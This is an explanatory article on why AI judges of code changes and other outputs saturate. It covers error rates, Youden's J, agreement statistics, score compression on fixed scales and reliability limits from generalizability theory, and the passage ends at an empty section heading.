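# Why AI judges of code changes stop telling good changes from bad ones

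## What does it mean for a judge of code changes to saturate?

A programmer who wants to fix a bug or add a feature copies a project's code, changes some of the lines, and offers the result to the project's maintainers. The edit is called a patch, and a patch submitted for review on a hosting site such as GitHub is called a pull request. The maintainers read it, may ask for corrections, and then merge it into the shared code or decline it.

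Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these changes, and people struggle to keep up with reviewing them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A common response is to give part of the reviewing to a second model, called a judge. The judge reads a change, sometimes runs code, and returns a score, a preference or a verdict of accept or reject. It saturates when it gives nearly every change the same favorable verdict, so its verdicts do little to help a team tell which changes are good.

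### Where a judge sits and what it returns

In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, a judge can grade the answers by itself or alongside automated tests. In training, its score can serve as the reward, the number that training pushes the model to raise. In a development team, it can act as a gate that every change must pass before merge. Trust My Bot, the agent software listed as the affiliation of two of the reviewer study's three authors, gates every push of new code this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both benchmark scores and training rewards as proxies that can improve while the quality they stand for remains uncertain.

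Few studies have looked at AI judges of patches. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering. The models graded generated code in 27 of those studies but patches in only five. Much of the evidence on how judges score therefore comes from chat answers, summaries and mathematics. The same arithmetic applies to code, though the size of an effect may differ.

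The information given to judges varies widely. The reviewer that Shen and colleagues tested as a gate received the issue, meaning the bug report or request behind the patch, and the code of Django, a Python web framework, with the patch already applied. It could read files, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It had no internet access except the connection to the model itself, and the experimenters withheld the official fix and the tests used to determine whether the patch was correct. They instructed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. It could comment on style or complexity in its feedback, but could not fail the patch for either. Other judges have a reference solution for comparison, although He and colleagues note that many work without one.

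A pointwise judge scores one change at a time, either on a scale such as 1 to 10 or as accept or reject. A pairwise judge chooses the better of two changes, and a listwise judge ranks several. A gate almost always has to be pointwise, because most pull requests have no competing change to compare against. Scores also crowd together most easily in pointwise judging, because nothing in the task requires the judge to use the lower part of its scale.

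### Saturation and discrimination

Ulurmak and Kurban define saturation in benchmarks as reduced discriminative range among the models of interest, and they decline to set a raw score at which it begins. Scores can bunch together well below the ceiling or still differ usefully near it, so a high average alone does not amount to saturation. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes the same condition in judges of summaries. The problem emerged during an effort to choose among newer and cheaper models for production use, when the judge's scores proved less useful than before for picking the best one.

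Discrimination is how well a judge's verdicts separate correct changes from wrong ones. Measuring it takes ground truth, meaning evidence of correctness that does not depend on the judge's opinion, such as test results or later failures. That evidence can itself be mistaken. Given some ground truth, an accept-or-reject judge has two error rates:

- The wrong-acceptance rate, *m*, is the fraction of wrong changes that the judge accepts. Shen and colleagues call it false success.
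- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the fraction of correct changes that the judge rejects.

Each is a fraction of its own class, so neither depends on how many wrong changes happen to arrive. W. J. Youden proposed a single number in 1950 to summarise the equivalent rates of a diagnostic test:

*J* = 1 − *m* − *f*

Youden's *J* is 1 when the judge makes no errors. A judge that accepts everything has *m* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its *J* is 0. *J* is also 0 for a judge that rejects everything or tosses a coin. A negative *J* means that the judge accepts a larger share of the bad changes than of the good ones. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates. It equals (1 + *J*)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

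For a judge that returns scores, *J* depends on where the team sets the pass mark. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of correct changes that pass against the share of wrong changes that pass, for every possible mark. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that *J* is the height of a point on this curve above the diagonal, where a guessing judge would lie. The area under the curve summarises all the pass marks. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct change scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none.

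Suppose a judge gives every correct change a 10 and every wrong change a 9. The average is high and the scores span only a tenth of the scale, but the area under the curve is 1 because every correct change scores above every wrong one. A team that sets its pass mark at 7 will accept every change and get a *J* of 0. Raising the mark to 10 would let it accept all the correct changes and reject all the wrong ones, for a *J* of 1.

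### Three states behind the same high scores

If a judge gives nearly every change a 9 or a 10, the team using it may be in any of three situations, and the team can't tell which from a histogram of the scores.

The changes may in fact be good, for example because the model that writes them has improved or because earlier tests have removed the failures. The wrong share, *w*, the fraction of incoming changes that are wrong, is then close to zero, and the high scores are accurate. The judge may still be able to reject a bad change.

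The judge may be unable to detect the faults. This is the danger with plausible-but-wrong patches, which pass the available tests. If they look to the judge like correct patches, *m* approaches 1, and a finer scale would not help because the scores would contain no information about which patches are correct.

The scale may instead be too coarse to record a difference that the judge detects between two changes, so the judge typically gives both an 8 or both a 9.

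Research on other tasks shows that scores can crowd together because of the judge rather than the material. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares judges on the same pool of candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Judges built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used a broad part of a 1-to-10 scale, while judges built on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models put most of their scores near 10. Since the judges read the same solutions, the quality of the solutions can't explain this difference. The paper's histograms don't show whether the Qwen judges missed errors or noticed them but still gave high scores. Nor does a wide spread prove that a judge is accurate, since random scores would also be spread out.

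*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on responses labeled as preferred or rejected, so the pool did contain worse answers, at least by those labels. Preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10. But two of the judges gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8, and ties were frequent.

The clearest sign that a judge's scale is too coarse is that the judge can distinguish responses better when the format changes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the best of four chat responses for each of 5,000 prompts. Pointwise scores tied in 67% of the comparisons between responses, and the judge's picks achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. In a separate audit with two responses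 per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that figure from 21.1% to 61.2%. Much of the loss in this case therefore came from the scale, since direct comparison would not have helped a judge that could not distinguish the responses.

Statistics that need no ground truth are not enough to assess a judge, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers and a ten-item checklist for each question, so that the right verdict on every item was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned readable verdicts on 180 of the answers. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free answer key. In simulation, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%,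 so the coefficient mostly reflected the mix of answers. The judge's accuracy was measured by its two error rates. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

People can also disagree about what counts as a wrong code change. Shen and colleagues labelled 55 patches as wrong, mostly because they failed a strengthened set of tests. In a later check, a language model found that for 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks for. If that reading is right, a reviewer that accepts those 32 patches has made no mistake, and part of its apparent failure to spot wrong patches comes from incorrect labels.

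### How the acceptance rate depends on the wrong share

Most teams know one number about their judge without any extra work, the fraction of changes that it accepts. Call this *A*. Accepted changes come from two sources. A fraction 1 − *w* of incoming changes are correct, and the judge accepts 1 − *f* of those. The remaining fraction *w* are wrong, and it accepts *m* of those. Adding the two gives

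*A* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w m*

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *w* gives

*A* = (1 − *f*) − *w*(1 − *f* − *m*) = (1 − *f*) − *w J*

The acceptance rate is therefore a straight line in *w* with a slope of −*J*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation in terms of the true share of correct answers. It also gives the extreme case of a judge that passes everything, which produces a perfect score whatever the truth. Such a judge has a *J* of 0, so its line is flat. Collot and colleagues describe a judge as a linear filter because it multiplies any real difference between two models by *J*. If one model gets 10% of its changes wrong and another 20%, a judge with a *J* of 0.45 produces acceptance rates only 4.5 points apart.

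A hypothetical example shows what happens as the incoming changes improve. A judge rejects 5% of correct changes and accepts 50% of wrong ones, so its *J* is 0.45, and it receives 10,000 changes at a time.

| Wrong share *w* | Acceptance rate *A* | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Share of rejections that are truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
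| 20% | 86% | 1,000 | 400 | 71% |
| 5% | 92.75% | 250 | 475 | 34% |

The judge is the same in every row. When half the changes are wrong, nine in ten rejections are justified, so a developer should take them seriously. When one change in twenty is wrong, two in three rejections are false alarms, and a developer who has learned to override the judge is usually right to do so. Justified rejections and false alarms are equally common when about 9% of changes are wrong.

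The gate is still useful in the last row, where it stops half of the wrong changes and lowers the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 5% to 2.7%. But it also rejects nearly two correct changes for each wrong one. A typical verdict from this judge gives about 0.21 bits of information about whether the change is correct when *w* is 50%, but only about 0.05 bits when *w* is 5%. Saturation in this sense depends on both the judge and the pool, whereas *J* depends only on the judge, provided its error rates hold steady.

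The acceptance rate also misstates the share of changes that are correct. Lee and colleagues show that a judge of this kind overstates that share when it is low and understates it when it is high. The invented judge accepts 72.5% of changes when 50% are correct, and 92.75% when 95% are. Even if every change were correct, it would accept only 95%, because of its false alarms. Someone who knows both error rates can calculate *w* from *A*, but can't work out the error rates from *A* alone. A judge that ignored the code and accepted 92.75% of changes at random would have the same acceptance rate as the judge in the last row of the table, but its 725 rejections would include only about 36 wrong changes, compared with 250 for the judge in the table.

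All of this assumes that *m* and *f* stay fixed while *w* falls. Collot and colleagues make the equivalent assumption, that a judge's error rates are the same across the models it compares, and list it as one of their method's limitations. For code, this assumption probably makes the judge look better than it is, since the easy faults are likely to disappear first.

### Why agreement with human labels can mislead

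Teams often validate a judge by having people label a sample of changes and counting how often the judge agrees. When most changes are good, a judge can score well on this measure by accepting nearly everything. When 5% of changes are wrong, the judge in the table agrees with correct labels 92.75% of the time. A judge that accepts every change, and so can't tell good changes from bad ones, agrees 95% of the time.

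Collot and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice when they compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy, or agreement with the true labels (0.90 versus 0.85), but the first had a higher Youden's *J* (0.61 versus 0.49).

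The problem is much older than language models. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe a case in which two examiners judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but 52 of those were dogs they both called fit. They both called only one dog unfit and disagreed on seven, so an index of agreement for the "unfit" verdict alone was 22%.

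The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each verdict:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the dogs kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that fit and unfit verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, it rose to 0.77.

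Statisticians disagree about what to make of such swings. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox that biases the statistic. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities, and reached 84% agreement with a kappa of 0.04. They recommend a different coefficient, AC1, which gave 0.88. That may fairly describe how often the evaluators agreed, but it is far too high as a measure of how well they told the two kinds of trial apart, because one of the three had put all 57 trials in the same category.

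Kappa is also flawed for this purpose because it varies with the mix of changes even when the judge stays the same. For the judge in the table, kappa is 0.45 when *w* is 50%, 0.51 when it is 20% and 0.37 when it is 5%. A gap between agreement and kappa can also have causes other than a dominant class. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts had compared in pairs. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, although the human labels were balanced between the first answer, the second and a tie. Part of that gap probably arises because the agreement figure excludes the pairs that people called ties.

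Correlation between scores and labels can hide the same weakness. In the selection experiment on chat responses, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 across the whole dataset but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, which were the ones the judge had to choose between. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts.

For an accept-or-reject judge, it is safer to report *m* and *f* separately, along with the number of wrong changes used to estimate *m*. That number is often small. If 5% of changes are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten wrong ones, so the estimate of how many faults the judge lets through is based on about ten cases.

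## Why do scores bunch together as the graded changes improve?

A judge that scores code changes one at a time compares each one with a description of good work. That description usually stays the same while the models that write the changes improve. At first the changes satisfy it to different degrees, so their scores differ. Once nearly every change satisfies all of it, nearly all of them get full marks, even if they still differ in ways the description leaves out. Researchers call this loss of range "score compression".

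### How fixed criteria use up a scale

Suppose a judge checks each change against ten yes-or-no criteria, makes no mistakes, and awards a point for each criterion met. Suppose also that every change has the same chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average score | Changes that score 10 | Pairs of changes that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% | 19% |
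| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 46% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 83% |

In the last row, five out of six pairs tie even though the judge made no errors. A criterion that every change meets adds a point to every score, so it can't affect the order. A fault that none of the ten criteria covers, such as a crash on an unusual input, doesn't affect the score.

Whole-number scales hide small differences, because a judge that would give two changes 8.6 and 9.4 if it could has to give both a 9. Prompts also tend to describe the upper marks only briefly. The judge prompt in *Preserving What Matters*, the study of summaries by a team at the business-software company ServiceNow, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but describes only 1, 5 and 10. On the hallucination axis, a 10 means that the source supports every claim in the summary. A competent summary meets that condition and earns a 10, so a better summary can't score higher.

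### Compression in ServiceNow's summaries

The ServiceNow team had eight models summarise 445 contracts and the text of 235 screenshots from bug reports. GPT-4.1 then judged every summary on faithfulness to the source, completeness, understandability, and absence of hallucination (invented content). The table gives the results for the contracts, where 1 is a perfect score. The span is the gap between the highest and lowest model averages. The last three rows are the team's replacement metrics. The last column is calculated from the published averages and leaves out GPT-4o, which scored far below the other models on several measures.

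| Measure on contracts | Lowest and highest model average | Span | Span without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 or less |
| Understandability | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.025 | about 0.02 |
| Faithfulness | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.057 | about 0.06 |
| Completeness | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.182 | 0.08 |
| Fact preservation | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Question preservation | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
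| Entity preservation | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Completeness scores stayed more spread out than scores on the other three original axes, probably because a short summary of a long contract has to leave something out. Scores on those three would have given a team almost no basis for choosing a model.

The same pattern appeared on three public collections totalling almost 16,000 scientific papers, government reports and patents, where the overall averages of five models lay between 9.00 and 9.55 out of 10 and no hallucination average fell below 9.97. The team also had screenshot text and judge prompts translated into nine languages. Across three models, three sets of screenshots and ten languages, counting the original, all 90 hallucination averages lay between 9.95 and 10.00. The eight models in the main experiment date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so models weaker than today's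 strongest were already scoring near the top of these scales.

These excerpts don't show whether the scores bunch together because the summaries are good, the judge misses faults, or the scale is too coarse. The ServiceNow team cautions that bunched scores do not imply equal quality.

### Whether a wider spread separates better

ServiceNow's remedy is to replace the overall impression with a list. GPT-4.1 first reads the source document and extracts its facts (usually 20 to 100), the questions that it answers, and the people, products and other entities in it, with their attributes. It labels each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail. It then checks each summary against the list, item by item, and every summary of the same document faces the same list. The fact preservation score is

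(main facts kept ÷ main facts in the source) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ supporting facts in the source)

The question preservation score has the same form, with questions in place of facts. The entity preservation score is the fraction of listed attributes that the summary keeps.

The second factor in the formula penalises detail, on the view that a summary should leave it out. One worked example uses a screenshot of Windows camera settings with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary by one of ServiceNow's own models kept two main facts and one supporting fact, for a score of 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary kept three main facts but scored lower, at 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25, because it also kept two supporting facts. GPT-4o scored higher on entity preservation, by 0.67 to 0.44.

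The new metrics spread the models further apart, which the ServiceNow team describes as restoring discrimination. But a wider spread doesn't show that a metric discriminates better. Multiplying every score by ten makes the spread ten times wider but leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, because the outputs stay in the same order. Showing that a metric discriminates better requires comparing it with an independent target, such as which summaries readers prefer. The study doesn't make this comparison. The team calls it the natural next step and notes that the screenshots, which have three human-written summaries each, would suit it well.

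The published averages allow a partial check, with mixed results. On the contracts, fact preservation and question preservation rank the eight models in the same order as the old completeness axis, apart from one tie, so the new metrics mostly widened the gaps between scores in a ranking the judge had already produced. Completeness had already put GPT-4.1-mini first, although the study presents it as a small model whose lead the original axes would have hidden.

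On the screenshots, the ranking by question preservation is nearly the reverse of the ranking by completeness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completeness (0.90) and the lowest question preservation (0.62) of the eight models, while GPT-4o-mini was next to last on completeness and first on question preservation. The human-written summaries scored 0.60 on question preservation, below every model. Either people summarise screenshots badly or the metric penalises details that people think worth including, and we can't tell which from the spread of the scores.

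Another of the team's experiments shows that a wider spread of scores doesn't always mean better scoring. Five models had to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words. Their average scores ranged from 4.2 to 6.8, compared with 9.1 to 9.4 on single documents, so the gap between best and worst grew from about 0.3 points to more than two. When the team read 30 of the low-scoring summaries, they found that the judge was comparing each one with a much longer reference text and treating omitted details as invented ones. A ServiceNow model that often exceeded the 100-word limit scored highest, although the data don't establish that the extra length was the reason.

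Even if a list of items doesn't spread the scores out, it lets a reader see which fact a summary lost and check whether the judge was right, which is hard to do with only a 9 out of 10.

### Judges that favor the top of the scale

Some of the bunching comes from how models use numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 problems in mathematics, science, programming, chat and instruction following. The same model then graded the answers on thirteen numerical scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases.

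Many of the answers were correct, so a high share of top scores is not a fault in itself. On a scale from 6 to 7, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 77.9% of the answers. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, given to 58.5% of the answers, and on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6. The judge seems to return a familiar number near the top and to adjust it poorly to the limits of the scale.

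The choice of scale affects any team that sets a pass mark. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, a 7.0 on the range from 6.2 to 7.2 becomes 80, while a 5 on the range from 0 to 5 becomes 100. A gate with a pass mark of 90 could therefore reject work on one scale and accept the same work on the other, even with the same judge and criteria. Scales as odd as 6.2 to 7.2 are rare in practice, but switching between ordinary scales also changed the results. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average converted score was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 on the scale from 0 to 10.

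The choice of scale affected rankings less than scores. When Kim and colleagues graded eight answer-writing models on six of the scales, using a mathematics benchmark and Arena-Hard, the order of the models never changed. A different scale can therefore change how much work passes a fixed mark without changing which model ranks higher, at least among those eight.

Instructions about the scale make scores more consistent but don't necessarily reduce bunching. Kim and colleagues told the judge to reserve the maximum for a fully correct answer and the minimum for a completely wrong one. On programming problems scored on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale (after conversion to 0 to 100) fell from 93.7% to 28.6%. The instruction made the scales agree by restoring the concentration of scores at the top, with 65.7% of the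 programs getting the maximum. When the prompt instead listed the permitted values, only 11.4% got the maximum, and agreement with the 0-to-5 scale was much worse.

A judge that often gives top marks can still separate right answers from wrong ones. On two sets of science and mathematics questions with known answers, GPT-5-mini's scores had an area under the curve of 0.913. The seventeen judges tested ranged from 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. But the prompt included the reference answer wherever one existed, which makes the task far easier than reviewing a patch without the official fix.

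*Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the mathematics study in which the Qwen judges' scores crowded near 10 and the GPT-OSS judges' scores did not, makes a similar point with a harder task. Each problem came with nine model-written solutions, usually four correct and five wrong, so the researchers could check whether the broader spread went with better judgment. It did, but only slightly:

| Judge | Use of the 1-to-10 scale | Area under the curve | Top-ranked solution correct |
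|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Strongest crowding near 10 | 0.695 | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Crowded near 10 | 0.658 | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Broad | 0.714 | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Broad | 0.690 | 72.1% |

The judge with the strongest crowding had a slightly higher area under the curve than the smaller GPT-OSS judge. It also placed 80.0% of the correct solutions among its top five, more than any of the other three judges. It was weaker at picking a single best solution, where small differences near the top matter most.

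The researchers ran every judge 64 times on each solution, which probably made judges whose scores bunch together look better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a judge gives one solution a 10 60 times and a 9 four times, and gives another a 10 50 times and a 9 14 times. The averages are 9.94 and 9.78, but a team that runs its judge once per change would usually see a 10 for both and miss the difference.

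Fuller descriptions of the scores did not prevent the bunching either. The prompt in this study explained the meaning of each score band (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9 and 10) and required a written analysis before the score.

### How much of a score comes from the system being graded

Benchmark designers often respond to close scores by adding more test questions. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) works out when that can help. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public chat benchmarks and a set that Anand selected because systems answered them differently.

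The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variance of scores into parts with different sources. Five of the parts matter when comparing systems:

- σ²(s), the system variance, measures how far apart the systems' true averages are. It is the signal.
- σ²(si), the system-by-item variance, measures how far systems do better or worse on particular questions.
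- σ²(sj), the system-by-judge variance, measures how far particular judges favor particular systems.
- σ²(sij) covers effects specific to one combination of system, question and judge.
- σ²(e) covers the differences that appear when the same judge scores the same answer again.

The number of questions is *n*ᵢ, the number of judges *n*ⱼ, and the number of repeated scores *n*ᵣ. The error variance of a system's average is then

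σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(sj)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(sij)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(e)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

In this model, question difficulty and a judge's general leniency don't directly affect comparisons between systems, because every system faces the same questions and judges. Leniency does harm only when it pushes scores so close to the maximum that the differences between systems shrink.

The reliability of a comparison is the share of the variance in those averages that is signal:

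*E*ρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(δ)]

It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional standard for a usable measurement. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, every term that has *n*ᵢ in its denominator shrinks to zero. Only the system-by-judge variance is left, so reliability can't rise above

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

If a judge gives higher scores to one model's style of code comments, that bias will be as strong in the thousandth pull request as in the first. Grading more pull requests gives a more precise estimate of the model's quality and the judge's bias combined, but doesn't separate the two. Adding judges with different tastes can average out the bias.

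The height of the ceiling depends on which judges the panel includes. Anand treats the six current-generation judges as the main panel, since a team would be more likely to use them. The full panel of nine also included a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider.

| Question set | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (six-judge panel) | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine-judge panel) |
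|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions and three repeated scores, and the larger numbers are extrapolated from the panel. In estimates based on all nine judges, none of the four sets reaches 0.8 with a single judge, however many questions a researcher adds, but three sets do in estimates based on the six current judges. The fourth, MT-Bench, misses by 0.002, and the uncertainty range is 0.68 to 0.87, so it is far from certain that it falls short. The algebra shows that there is a ceiling, but researchers have to measure its height for each panel.

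Anand also calculates the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems that stands out from the noise at the usual 95% level:

1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. With one judge from the panel of nine and 30 questions, the minimum was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the 5-point scale, depending on the set. Even with unlimited questions, it would be between 0.40 and 1.09. Anand found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale, and all 17 were smaller than the benchmark's minimum of 0.54 at its full 80 questions. That minimum comes from a general-purpose rubric and a panel that includes weak judges, so the minimum for the published papers may be lower.

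### What happens as the systems converge

The 42 systems ranged from models of 2024 or earlier to current ones, but a buyer today is more likely to be comparing models that are all good. When Anand restricted the analysis to ten current frontier models, system variance made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of all score variance on three of the four sets. It fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on Anand's selected questions, even though those questions had been chosen to tell systems apart. It stayed at about 4% on AlpacaEval 2. On the fourth set, Arena-Hard, it fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

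As systems become more alike, the maximum reliability of a judge's scores falls, even if the judge stays the same. If σ²(s) is 4 and σ²(sj) is 1, a single judge can approach a reliability of 0.8. If the systems converge until σ²(s) is also 1, the limit is 0.5. For neighbors in the true top ten, whose averages differed by about a hundredth of a point, Anand estimates that one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

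Choosing better test material once may not fix saturation permanently. Anand selected questions using five systems and a separate judge, keeping those on which the five systems' scores differed most. The selected questions worked well across the broad range of systems but poorly among the best ones. Questions that expose faults in older models may not expose any in newer ones, just as a criterion stops being useful when every change meets it.

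Changing the judge's instructions helped more than adding questions. Anand compared a general-purpose rubric with MT-Bench's own procedure on the same questions, systems and judges. The MT-Bench procedure raised the system's share of the variance from 4.8% to 8.4% and the single-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, and it cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. It differs from the general rubric in its wording, its 1-to-10 scale, and the reference answers it gives the judge for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. The experiment changed all three together, so we can't tell which helped. Reference answers are a strong candidate, because they give the judge something specific to check.

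When Anand broke the rubric into a checklist while selecting questions, the checklist separated the systems about four times worse than a single overall score, and Anand dropped it. ServiceNow found the opposite with its itemised lists. The two used different tasks, and both measured separation only by how spread out the scores were, so neither result shows which format is more accurate.

High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Judges that all prefer longer answers will agree with one another even when that preference makes them wrong. On the three public sets, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the differences between systems. Anand also compared reliability with human judgment on SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with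 the experts only from 0.596 to 0.710. Across all designs, the judges found 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, while guessing would have found about 19%.

Using human raters would not obviously reduce disagreement between raters. On the same summaries, the tendency of particular raters to favor particular systems, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for the language models, 0.34 for the experts and 0.67 for paid crowd workers.

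### Asking which of two outputs is better

The ceiling almost disappears when judges compare two outputs directly. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, showing each pair in both orders. In the main calculation, which used the 11 systems with complete enough data, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (uncertainty range 0.934 to 1.000), and one judge reached a reliability of 0.93 with the 24 questions.

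This result is strong partly because the systems compared ranged widely, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. Without the 2023 models, the system's share of the variance fell by about half, but the ceiling was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first. The lower end of the uncertainty range in this narrower test was 0.824, above the ceilings of 0.600 to 0.792 from scoring one answer at a time with the general rubric and all nine judges. However, the narrower test's result is not clearly better than those from the six current judges, two of whose ceilings were above 0.9.

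A likely explanation is that direct comparison is easier for the judge, which doesn't have to apply a scale consistently or decide whether competent work deserves a 9 or a 10. A comparison can also separate two excellent outputs that would both get the top score. This is consistent with the chat-response experiment in which Landesberg's judge recovered nearly three times as much of the possible improvement from direct comparisons as from scores.

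However, comparison introduces its own bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than when the same answer appeared second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove it. The median of 53 win-rate improvements that Anand found in published papers was 7.0 points, less than the effect of position. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

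Small differences remain hard to detect even then. With one judge and both orders, the minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and still 9.8 with 805. Of the 53 published improvements, 37 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference at their benchmark's usual size. This calculation applies Anand's judges and questions to other people's tests.

Most pull requests have no alternative version to compare against, so a development team that wanted comparisons could have its coding model write two patches for each issue and let the judge choose the better one. Both patches could be wrong, so the team would still need some other check before merging the chosen patch.

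### What these measurements say about code

Almost all of this evidence concerns summaries, chat answers, science questions and mathematics. MT-Bench includes some coding questions, but Anand gives no separate result for them. The nearest measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, who included 175 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini graded its own programs, and on a common scale of 0 to 100 the average depended on the range in the prompt:

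| Range given to the judge | Average score for the same programs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 85.1 |
| 0 to 10 | 82.9 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 81.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 79.4 |

The choice of scale affects scores for code. On average across the twelve alternatives to the 0-to-5 scale, 11.8% of programs' scores shifted by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. By the 10-point measure, code was about half as sensitive as instruction following (26.0%) and close to science questions (13.4%). By the 20-point measure, it was the most sensitive of the four subjects with checkable answers. The study tested how well the scales separate right answers from wrong ones only on science and mathematics questions, so it doesn't show whether any scale is better at separating working programs from broken ones.

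These programs also differ from pull requests, because each solves a self-contained puzzle, whereas a patch has to fit thousands of lines of existing code. The judge in this experiment scored programs without running any code. A judge that runs tests might show less system-by-judge variance, because judges have less room to disagree about a patch that fails a test. It might equally show more, if judges choose different tests to run. Measuring this would require several judges to repeatedly score patches from several models for the same issues, with the correctness of each patch established separately.

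Anand's ceiling would then apply to a team choosing between coding models on their average scores. A merge gate, however, accepts or rejects one change at a time, so averaging over many changes can't correct a mistake about any one of them. For a gate, the size of the problem depends on the wrong-acceptance rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*, measured on real patches.

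## How many wrong patches does a judge still accept?

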